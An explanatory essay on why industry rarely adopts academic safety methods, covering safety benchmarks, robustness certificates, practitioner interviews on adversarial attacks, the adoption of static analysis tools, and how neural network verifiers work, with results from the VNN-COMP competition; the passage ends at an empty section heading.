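### What happens to a safety benchmark after publication

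A typical safety benchmark for language models consists of a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers, and it measures something like toxicity, bias or how readily the model helps with a crime. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed, between November 2025 and January 2026, five people who had built such benchmarks. Four worked in industry at the time, though some of them also had substantial academic experience.

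Of the five benchmark creators, only one made regular updates. The other four had changed nothing since publication and had no plans to. All five knew that benchmarks get worse with age. Once the prompts are public, developers may accidentally train models on them, and a model can then score well because the questions were in its training data. Ideas of what is harmful and the tricks people use to get round safeguards also change. The creator who updated his benchmark gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and treated replacing it as a regular cost.

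The developers often didn't know whether anybody used their work. One had posted his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but stopped because he saw no sign of use. Another said that an update would need new data, which was hard to get in his field, mental health. The developers described upkeep as expensive and poorly rewarded. Publishing habits probably add to this, since researchers can usually get a paper out of a new benchmark but not out of correcting an old one.

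The participants in industry did not use published benchmarks to decide whether their own systems were safe. They relied on internal tests that drew on user logs, user complaints and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. One participant described these tests as constantly adapting. Companies here need a measure of safety, which academics produce, but they build their own because the published benchmarks do not change.

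Benchmarks also tend to leave out the hard cases. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks. For 94% of them, the creators acknowledged some uncertainty about the right answers, and they often dealt with it by dropping examples on which their human judges disagreed. This makes the score cleaner, but a company's moderators may spend much of their time on such cases. One interviewee had organised training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get clinicians to agree on what counts as harm in a conversation about mental health. Another thought that the disagreement was real and that a good benchmark should record it.

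Li and colleagues held only five interviews, with participants they found through their own contacts and social media, so their study can't establish how common any of this is. They call it an early snapshot. It is more useful as an account of how a benchmark can fall out of use without its author noticing.

### The defence of unfashionable research

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue, for several reasons, that research on robustness certificates is still worthwhile. They admit that practitioners have not widely adopted the certificates and that companies are willing to deploy networks that adversarial examples can fool. They also accept that the attacker usually assumed is unrealistic in both of the ways that Evtimov and colleagues described.

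One reason to study tiny changes is that resistance to them is a minimum requirement. A real attacker might do something cruder, but a network that fails when pixels change by an invisible amount is unlikely to withstand stickers or projected images. Such a network must also be relying on something in the picture that has no meaning to people, which is a defect even if nobody attacks it. Researchers can also extend the techniques to other kinds of change. A rotated photograph may differ from the original in nearly every pixel, but a researcher can limit the angle instead and prove that the answer stays the same for every rotation within that limit.

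Another reason is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. "Any picture that looks the same to a person" is closer to what a company cares about, but nobody knows how to define it mathematically. A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but the attacker could try to fool both networks at once. Although the distance between two pictures' pixel values is a poor substitute for human judgement, Mangal and colleagues argue that it is the measure people can prove things about.

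They also work out what a certificate offers that a test against known attacks can't. Take the share of inputs that a network labels correctly and for which it has a certificate at distance ε, and call this its verified accuracy. For every attacker who stays within that distance,

accuracy under attack ≥ verified accuracy.

If the verified accuracy is 60%, no such attacker can push the real accuracy below 60%, even with a method that hasn't been invented yet. This guarantee assumes that a change within ε never alters what the picture shows. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this assumption fails for about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 photographs at the usual distance, so the guarantee is safer at smaller distances.

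Verifiable robustness has come with a large loss of accuracy. The one network on the CIFAR-10 list that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust dates from 2020. It has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Mangal and colleagues argue that such a loss isn't mathematically necessary. If pictures of different things are always at least 2ε apart, then a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and could even be easy to certify. That is a good reason to keep looking for one, though it doesn't show how to train it.

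A broader argument also supports research with no immediate user. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. Both took decades to become profitable, and a funder who required an immediate user would probably have stopped the work. The argument is right about research in general, but people can use it to excuse almost any project, because they remember the ideas that succeeded and forget the rest. It is also more convincing for new ideas than for a half-point improvement on a ten-year-old test.

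Even that test has been useful in ways its critics tend to overlook. Its fixed attacker and public list let researchers discover that some celebrated defences did not work. Bartoldson and colleagues found the flaw in the benchmark by trying to get the best score on it.

### Safety research outside peer review

Avoiding conferences might help if they push researchers towards the wrong problems, and many safety researchers have done so. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that much of the work has moved to AI companies and non-profit groups, which often publish on their own websites or on LessWrong, an online forum. This is understandable, because even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also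 unpaid and often poor, and overworked reviewers increasingly use chatbots to do it.

The alternative has its own faults. Many of the researchers live in the same few places, know each other socially and depend on the same donors, so an idea can become dominant without much outside scrutiny. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. Critics quoted by Transformer give the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the surge of interest in it is misguided and stems from the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Some language researchers in universities complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences.

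Companies also screen what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. This influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. Both spoke anonymously and about one company, but such an incentive would produce the pattern Strauss and colleagues found, in which few corporate papers addressed harm to users.

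David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. If Bunzel is right, robustness researchers also write mainly for one another, so neither group is writing for the engineers who might use its methods.

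## What a company needs before it adopts a safety tool

When researchers asked engineers why they don't use academic defences, most of the answers concerned how companies organise work. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who build machine learning models for companies or supply the data for them. They recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, with an advertisement that didn't mention security, so the sample shouldn't lean towards people who care about it. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

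The participants learned what their projects, compliance courses or degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Compliance training covered topics such as passwords and phishing emails. Three people had studied attacks at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in any detail. Several participants who turned to research papers found them hard to read and harder to apply.

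Most participants also had no way of telling whether they were at risk. Only one tested models against attacks before release, and none watched for attacks afterwards. Some were confident for bad reasons. One, whose firm let clients send inputs to its models over the internet, thought an attacker would have to break into the firm's servers to use adversarial examples. But an attacker can often find such examples by sending ordinary requests and studying the answers.

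Nobody seemed sure who would be responsible for a defence. Participants suggested the security programmer, the web developers or the company's owner. Those who saw the point of a defence still had to find time for it, and one described projects so short that they left no energy for security. Another, at a defence contractor, thought proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Participants also disagreed about whether a loss of accuracy would be acceptable. One expected customers to accept some loss if an attack could ruin the whole project, while another said a bank would refuse because it would lose money.

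Many said they would first look for a ready-made defence in the software library or cloud service they already used, but none knew of one. One suggested that a mention in TensorFlow would raise awareness, apparently unaware that TensorFlow's security guidance already linked to free software for testing models.

Mink and colleagues set out to find obstacles, but their sample is too small and unusual to show how common each one is. Most participants worked on tasks such as forecasting sales, predicting property prices and transcription, where a wrong answer rarely injures anyone.

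In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. They asked each person to draw a system they had worked on and mark where an attacker might strike. Seven of the 15 doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four said this kind of security was someone else's responsibility. A participant who worked on medical software couldn't see what anyone would gain from fooling the model. Of the 14 people who answered a question about their company's goals for AI, 13 said performance was a goal and six said security was.

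The participants who doubted that attackers were a threat may have been right about their own products. But a participant from a cybersecurity firm had seen plenty of criminals commit semi-automated fraud through gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that the research field existed. Eight participants also mentioned measures that make attacks on a model harder, though they had often introduced them for other reasons. For instance, one company sent uncertain cases back for retraining because this improved the model. Companies have a reason to adopt methods with everyday benefits like this even if they don't expect attacks.

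### When a loss of accuracy pays

A company that turns down a defence may be making a sensible decision, depending on a few numbers. Take an imaginary company whose model makes a million decisions a year and gets 95% of them right. Adversarial training would lower that to 90% and so add 50,000 ordinary errors. Suppose that a successful attack costs as much as 100 ordinary errors. If A is the number of attacks that the method prevents, N the number of decisions, d the loss of accuracy and k the cost of an attack in ordinary errors, the method pays only when

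A > N · d / k = 1,000,000 × 0.05 / 100 = 500.

That is one prevented attack for every 2,000 decisions, not counting engineers' pay. If the method stops only half of all attacks, the company must face more than 1,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed. A loss of five points is also fairly optimistic. With the average gap of 12 points that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10, the threshold rises to 1,200 prevented attacks.

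The company should also compare adversarial training with cheaper defences. Suppose adversarial training would prevent 600 attacks, but blocking users after several suspicious inputs would prevent 400 of them at almost no cost. Adversarial training would then prevent only 200 more attacks, which is no longer enough to justify its price.

Few of the interviewees could have estimated A, because they didn't monitor their models for attacks. The defence contractor's employee was an exception, as he said his team saw attacks all the time. Somebody who has never seen an attack will probably put A near zero, and the calculation then rules out any defence that reduces accuracy. The doubts that Bieringer and colleagues recorded can therefore lead a company to reject such defences before anyone has looked at a method.

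The answer changes again when somebody else suffers the harm. For example, if criminals fool a face recognition system, the person they impersonate may lose more than the company that made the system. The table uses the same imaginary model and assumes the company bears the full cost of ordinary errors.

| Who pays for a successful attack | Cost to the company, in ordinary errors | Attacks the method must prevent |
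|---|---|---|
| The company pays for everything | 100 | more than 500 |
| Outsiders bear 90% and recover nothing | 10 | more than 5,000 |
| Outsiders bear 90%, and half of them recover their full loss | 55 | more than 909 |

Suppose that adversarial training would prevent 2,000 attacks. Across everyone affected, this would avoid harm equal to 200,000 ordinary errors, with a downside equal to 50,000. The company in the second row would gain only 20,000 and end up 30,000 worse off, so it would reasonably decline. Liability, meaning a legal duty to compensate the victims, would move that company towards the first row and lead it to adopt the training, even if the technology didn't improve.

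Making companies liable only for attacks could also give them too much reason to use adversarial training. Ordinary errors can hurt outsiders too, such as people wrongly refused a bank loan. If outsiders bear four fifths of the harm from the added errors, the company bears the equivalent of only 10,000 errors, and preventing 100 attacks is enough to justify the training. If it prevented 200 attacks, the company would benefit, but everyone together would be worse off by the equivalent of 30,000 errors. The law would have to cover both kinds of harm to give the company the right incentive.

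A victim would also have to show that an attack took place and that the company could have prevented it. This would be hard if the company kept no records of attacks, so liability might have little effect unless companies had a duty to keep them.

Customers can apply pressure sooner than courts can. One person told Mink and colleagues about taking security and privacy courses only because large clients wanted to see the certificates. The researchers knew of no such certificate covering attacks on machine learning, so clients had no standard one to ask for.

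### How companies took up bug-finding tools

Companies have adopted some academic methods for checking ordinary software. One is static analysis, which examines a program's code for errors without running it. In 2002, Coverity began selling a static analysis tool that came from a university research project, and by the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes what the tool's developers learned.

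Coverity's founders at first worked mainly to publish. They invented some checks, ran them over a few million lines of code, typically the Linux operating system, counted the errors and wrote a paper. They expected that a commercial version would need little more than attractive packaging. But customers would not let them change anything about the process for building programs, however badly it worked. Much of the customers' code also broke the official rules of the programming language, because the customers' compilers accepted it. Coverity had to assign a full-time team of some of its best engineers just to make the tool read such code.

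False alarms were a more serious threat. When more than about 30% of reports were wrong, people ignored the tool and began to dismiss real errors too. Coverity aimed for less than 20% and usually chose to reduce false alarms rather than find more errors. Programmers also tended to call a report false when they didn't understand it. For many years, Coverity therefore left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find them fairly easily, but many users couldn't follow the explanation. As a result, the commercial product lagged behind the research version in some ways.

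This experience is relevant to detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches every one of them but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. In 100,000 inputs, it raises 100 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are false. To bring that share below 30%, it could flag no more than about one familiar input in 2,300. A detector could therefore perform well in a paper, where half the test inputs may be unfamiliar, and still be useless to the person who has to answer its alarms.

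When shown a serious error in important code, some of Coverity's potential customers would shrug and say that the program would crash and somebody would call. The developers attributed this partly to a lack of accountability, since nobody gets blamed for a bug that the testers can't reproduce. Managers did care about the number of errors on record, because they could earn a bonus if it fell. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when it installed a better version of the tool, which reported 3,600, and the manager was furious. After experiences like this, Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5% from one version to the next, even if this meant giving up better analysis.

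Facebook got developers to act on a tool's error reports by changing when they received them. In 2013 it bought a start-up with a static analysis tool called Infer, which grew out of academic work on program proofs. Engineers first ran Infer every night over the whole Android app and assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to the developers who seemed best placed to fix the errors. The developers acted on almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. The engineers then had Infer comment on each code change while colleagues were reviewing it. Developers fixed more than 70% of the errors it reported during review, and by 2019 they had fixed over 100,000.

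The developers explained that they were already thinking about the code during a review, whereas a report on something else forced them to drop what they were doing. A comment on a new change also reached the person who had just written it, while an old error might have been made by someone who had since left the company. Timing wasn't the only difference, since the overnight reports were few and concerned old code, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) gives a related reason to report errors early. Engineers could fix a defect within minutes while writing the code and within hours during review, but a fix could take days once the defect had reached users.

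Most of Coverity's customers also ran its tool overnight, and not all of them ignored it. But they had paid for it, and many had a manager who tracked the results. Overnight reports can work if somebody is responsible for them. Facebook's change made whoever wrote the new code responsible, so no manager had to assign the work.

### Airbus and the cost of a proof

Coverity and Facebook gave up the guarantee that their tools would find every error of a given kind, but Airbus kept it. Airbus uses Astrée, a sound static analyser, to prove that flight control programs contain no run-time errors, such as a division by zero or a number too large for the space reserved for it. Astrée works out a range for each variable that is sure to include every value the variable can take, and raises an alarm if the range includes a forbidden value. The ranges are often wider than necessary, which causes false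 alarms.

ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page by the tool's developers, says they first reached zero false alarms on the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, reports that in 2003 the tool analysed 132,000 lines of an Airbus flight control program in 80 minutes. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that the analysis for the larger A380 took 14 hours, again without false alarms.

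Getting such results took a good deal of work. In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe analysing a program of about 200,000 lines, with each run lasting about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms. Many of them came from one small routine, where Astrée's estimate of a variable's range grew by a factor of 200 or more each time the routine appeared. Airbus could not fix this itself, so the toolmakers added a new setting, and the number fell to 327. An engineer then traced most of the rest to a widely used routine for reading values from tables. A hint in that routine made Astrée analyse each table position separately, which reduced the number to 11.

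At least one of those 11 was a real problem. The program checked that two inputs from the hardware were large enough and then divided by their sum, but the inputs could change between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris report that an engineer who was not a specialist in the method eventually reduced the alarms to zero.

They also warn that any change to the program can bring back so many false alarms that the supplier has to adapt the tool again. Airbus therefore needed a close relationship with one supplier and had to share details of its software. An aircraft maker can justify this because the program matters so much and checking it already accounts for much of its development cost. The aircraft maker also needs tool qualification, the evidence an authority requires before it accepts a tool's output in place of a human check. A company that sells shopping recommendations has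 less need for such a tool and less patience for the work involved.

### What people who write proofs complain about

Astrée proves only that certain errors can't happen, whereas deductive verification can prove that a program does its job. An engineer writes down what the code should do, and software helps construct a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who use the method and analysed 29 of the interviews. Only nine of the 30 worked in industry, though 27 discussed industrial projects, and 17 had helped develop a tool they used. They probably think better of the method than most engineers would, so their complaints are more telling.

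Nineteen of the 29 said that the work takes a lot of expertise. Sixteen complained about slow tools. One became annoyed after ten seconds, and another called a wait of more than 30 seconds unbearable. Airbus could accept a six-hour wait because its engineers were checking a nearly finished program. But someone writing a proof tries a step, sees whether it works and tries another, so every delay interrupts the work.

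The participants had mixed feelings about automation. Ten wanted more of it or described its absence as a problem. But when an automatic tool fails to find a proof, the user often can't tell whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or the tool stopped searching too soon. Nine described the tools as black boxes, and eight wanted to see more of their inner workings. Some users had to hide facts from the tool because it worked poorly when it had too many to process. They had to understand how the tool behaved to help it find proofs, although automation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

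Ten participants said that a counterexample, a specific input on which the code breaks its specification, was or would be useful after a failed proof. It helps the user find the mistake, and a colleague without training in proofs can understand it. Fifteen participants found it hard to communicate with such colleagues. Neural network verifiers may have an advantage here, since they can also search for counterexamples, and an engineer can look at a misclassified photograph without knowing how the verifier found it.

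Twelve of the 29 raised the problem of keeping proofs up to date. When the code changes, somebody has to repair the proof, and often the specification too. Eight also complained that proofs were unstable, so that a small change to a definition could break proofs elsewhere for no obvious reason. Brugger and colleagues conclude that verification works best on code that hardly changes. They acknowledge that this is in tension with their recommendation to start verification early in development, when code changes most.

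22 participants said the software's importance was a key reason to verify it, and 12 counted finding real errors as a success. Verification has been adopted where a failure would be very expensive and the code is stable. Many companies have little code that meets both conditions.

### Models that change every few weeks

Frequent retraining makes maintenance harder. A programmer who changes one function in ordinary software can often leave the proofs about the others alone. For reasons like this, 12 of the 29 participants stressed the value of dividing proofs into parts. A network's weights can't be divided by role in the same way, so the company usually has to repeat the whole check after retraining.

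Computing time needn't be the biggest obstacle to rechecking a model after it is retrained. Suppose a company retrains its model every three weeks and checks each new version on 10,000 photographs, at one minute per photograph. One computer would take about a week, a third of the time until the next model arrives. A hundred computers would finish in under two hours. If the verifier is automatic and the requirement stays the same, nobody has to rewrite a proof by hand either.

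When a proof about ordinary software fails, a programmer can usually trace the failure to some piece of code and change it. A neural network that fails a check usually needs more training, which may correct its output on one photograph but cause errors on others. The company then has to delay the release or ship the model without the certificate. After this has happened a few times, a manager may well drop the check.

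Coverity's trouble with changing results could recur here. Two versions of a network might both have certificates for 60% of the test photographs, but not for the same ones. The researcher would report no change, while the customer would see that hundreds of photographs had lost their guarantee since last month. A company would need a rule for how many lost guarantees to accept, and the percentage researchers usually publish would not help it write one.

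### Proofs written by language models

Eight of the 29 participants hoped that language models would write specifications and proofs for them, and one thought this could considerably change the balance of costs and benefits. Proofs are a good task for language models because software can check every step, so mistakes along the way don't matter as long as the final proof passes. A model could also repair proofs after each change to the code, which would ease the complaints about both expertise and maintenance.

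If proofs took less work, most of the remaining work would be in the specification. Eleven participants said that verification was feasible only with clear requirements, or of little use without them. One of them said the bottleneck was writing down what somebody intends. A language model can draft a specification, but a person still has to check that it describes what the company wants. Another participant found specifications harder to understand than code. If nobody reads the draft carefully, the company may end up proving the wrong requirement.

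The full specification for a program that sorts a list is that the output contains the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody knows how to specify a pedestrian detector in terms of pixels, which is why engineers train a network on examples. A language model could suggest rules about what pedestrians look like, but somebody would have to check them against photographs that people had labelled. A proof that the detector follows those rules would be only as reliable as the labels.

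Language models could be more useful for partial requirements, like those Katz and colleagues proved for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Once an aircraft expert had chosen the distances, a model could write such requirements in the form a verifier needs.

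## How neural network verifiers work and how large a network they can handle

A neural network verifier takes a network, a property and a time limit. The property specifies a region of inputs, such as every image within two brightness levels of a given photograph, and the outputs allowed there, such as the label "pedestrian". The verifier returns a proof that the property holds, a counterexample, or "unknown", which often means that time ran out.

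A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so researchers also ask whether a verifier is complete, meaning that with enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. In practice, even a complete verifier often runs out of time before it finds either.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

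Most of the networks that verifiers handle well use a unit called a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which each lie between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

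The verifier must prove that y is at most 3. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it, much as Astrée does for the variables in flight control software. Here x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2. h2 has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 4.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to be 2. But h1 is 2 only if x2 is 1, and h2 is 2 only if x2 is −1. Interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as if they were independent, so it misses the conflict.

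A more careful method splits the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU is active.

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

In every case y is at most 2, which proves the property. Each case is easy to check because it fixes whether each ReLU outputs zero or its input, which leaves a linear formula. Standard software can find the maximum of such a formula quickly, even when it has thousands of variables.

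### Why the number of cases grows so fast

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ. The verifier only needs to split undecided ReLUs, which are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. If interval arithmetic shows that a ReLU's input always lies between 0.5 and 2, that ReLU is active throughout the region and needs no split. A smaller input region leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, which is one reason why tiny pixel changes are easier to verify than large ones. Ten undecided ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

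A clever method can skip most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and such a method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of tests that illustrates the difficulty. Each test starts from a logic puzzle, which asks whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. One condition might be "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The tests' designer turned each puzzle into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

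With 1 for true and 0 for false, one way to encode the condition above is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have looked for a method like that since the early 1970s. This result concerns the worst case, though. The best verifiers solved all 100 puzzles in the competition, some with as many as 100 variables, in less than two minutes each.

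### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using bounds that are better than plain intervals. Linear relaxation replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

In the small network, l is −2 and u is 2 for both units, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives

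y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the property without any case split. The bounds are formulas in x1 and x2, so the two appearances of x2 cancel, whereas interval arithmetic had treated the two appearances as independent.

The line below the graph can have any slope a between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) ≥ a·z for every such a. With the same slope for both units, y ≥ 2a·x1 ≥ −2a. A slope of 1 gives y a lower bound of −2, while a slope of 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which is its true minimum. In a large network, the best slope differs from unit to unit. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, whose "alpha" refers to these slopes, searches for good ones by gradient ascent, a method similar to the one used to train networks.

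When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It splits on one undecided ReLU, computes new bounds for both cases, drops any case in which the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 2.5, but the bound is 3. The verifier splits on h1. If h1 is inactive, y is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is proved. If h1 is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on h2. In both resulting cases, y is at most 2. The proof needed three final cases instead of four, and in a network with hundreds of undecided units, the verifier can skip a huge number of cases.

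A split also provides information that can tighten the bounds. When h1 is active, x1 + x2 can't be negative, so the verifier can add any positive multiple of x1 + x2 to an upper bound on y and the bound will still hold. The beta in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to these multipliers, which the program also adjusts to get the tightest bound. These steps are simple arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, so graphics processors can work on many cases at once.

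### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, extended the simplex method, a standard way to maximise a linear formula, and delayed splitting on a ReLU for as long as possible. They tested it on the aircraft networks from a system called ACAS Xu. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one for each piece of turning advice. This gives it about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set during training.

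Researchers developed these networks as a compact replacement for large tables of precomputed advice. There seems to be no public record of an aircraft using the network version in service.

The networks are still a standard test. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes 186 checks on them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per check. Three tools solved all 186, and the overall winner took about two seconds for many of them. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware. The tools proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, showing that the property was false for the network tested.

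The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 checks. Thirteen tools took part on rented machines of equal cost, ten of them using a machine with a single graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero, so guessing would help a tool only if it was right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, and counted negative totals as zero.

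| Place | Tool | Score | Checks solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer, counting missing or invalid counterexamples. The ranking penalizes incorrect answers lightly. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 incorrect answers on one benchmark and lost its score for that benchmark, but still finished fourth overall. A company that wanted to rely on a proof would care more about the last column than about the ranking.

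Vibecheck is a new verifier that two developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 98% as many checks as the winner, whose developers had built on years of published research. This suggests that programming is no longer a big obstacle to having a good verifier. It doesn't show that a beginner could match this result, because Vibecheck used many of the same published techniques and one of its developers had already written another verifier.

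A company would still have to know how to use the verifier. The tools' developers chose the settings for each benchmark, and an ordinary engineer would not have their help. SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what a non-expert could achieve. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds, and never splits into cases. It solved 46% of the checks, while the winner solved 94%. Licences can also be a nuisance. Alpha-beta-CROWN needs a commercial optimisation program for some benchmarks, NNV needs MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source, although academics can use it for free.

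### Which networks the verifiers could handle

The winner's 94% depends heavily on small networks, because nearly a third of all the checks came from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported the previous year's results, which had the same winner. The overall totals for the two years aren't comparable, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, but several benchmarks appeared in both years.

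| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs in 2026 | Counterexamples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% | 139 | 47 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 100% | 100% | 45 | 17 |
| ViT (small photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 95.6% | 80.0% | 0 | 36 |
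| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% | 139 | 38 |
| VGGNet16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 100% | 100% | 18 | 0 |

All the figures are for alpha-beta-CROWN. The clearest improvement is on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the share rose by 15.5 points. The organisers appear to draw new images each year, so differences of a point or two mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

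The properties varied widely. Most of the image benchmarks test whether the label stays the same after small pixel changes. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied a network that predicts how long a part will last. One property to check was whether the prediction moves in the right direction as sensor readings change. Other benchmarks outside the table test whether a drone's controller is stable, or whether a network that plans electricity flows respects the limits of the power lines.

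A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The biggest network, VGGNet16, is almost 2,000 times as large as the ViT networks, yet the winner solved every check on it and left more than a third of the ViT checks unsolved. Only 18 checks covered VGGNet16. Some let the attacker change just one pixel, which leaves few units undecided, and the others allowed more changes, up to all 150,528 colour values.

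The number of inputs also matters, because a verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller regions, while doing the same for 3,072 pixel values gives 2³⁰⁷². One benchmark pairs an image generator with a network that judges the distance to a vehicle in the image. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which helps explain how the winning verifier solved 20 of the 21 checks.

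The ViT networks are hard to verify because they are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and uses curved functions, so linear bounds fit it less well. The benchmark's designers made the task easier by using only two or three layers, replacing one standard component with a simpler one, and limiting the attacker to changes of a single brightness level. The networks label only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. Despite these simplifications, the winner did no better on the ViT networks in 2026 than in 2025.

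Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT checks in 2026, while the winner reported 123. ACT's result is doubtful. The organisers check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar test for proofs, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of the ViT benchmark had removed almost all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its ViT result lowered the winner's score on that benchmark to 61.5 and accounts for most of the points the winner missed in the main track.

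In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 checks, while alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. If the counterexamples were valid, at least 19 of NNV's proofs must have been wrong. The organisers' main scoring, which left no margin for rounding errors, didn't penalise NNV for these proofs. An alternative scoring with a small margin penalised it for 19 incorrect answers.

### What time limits cost

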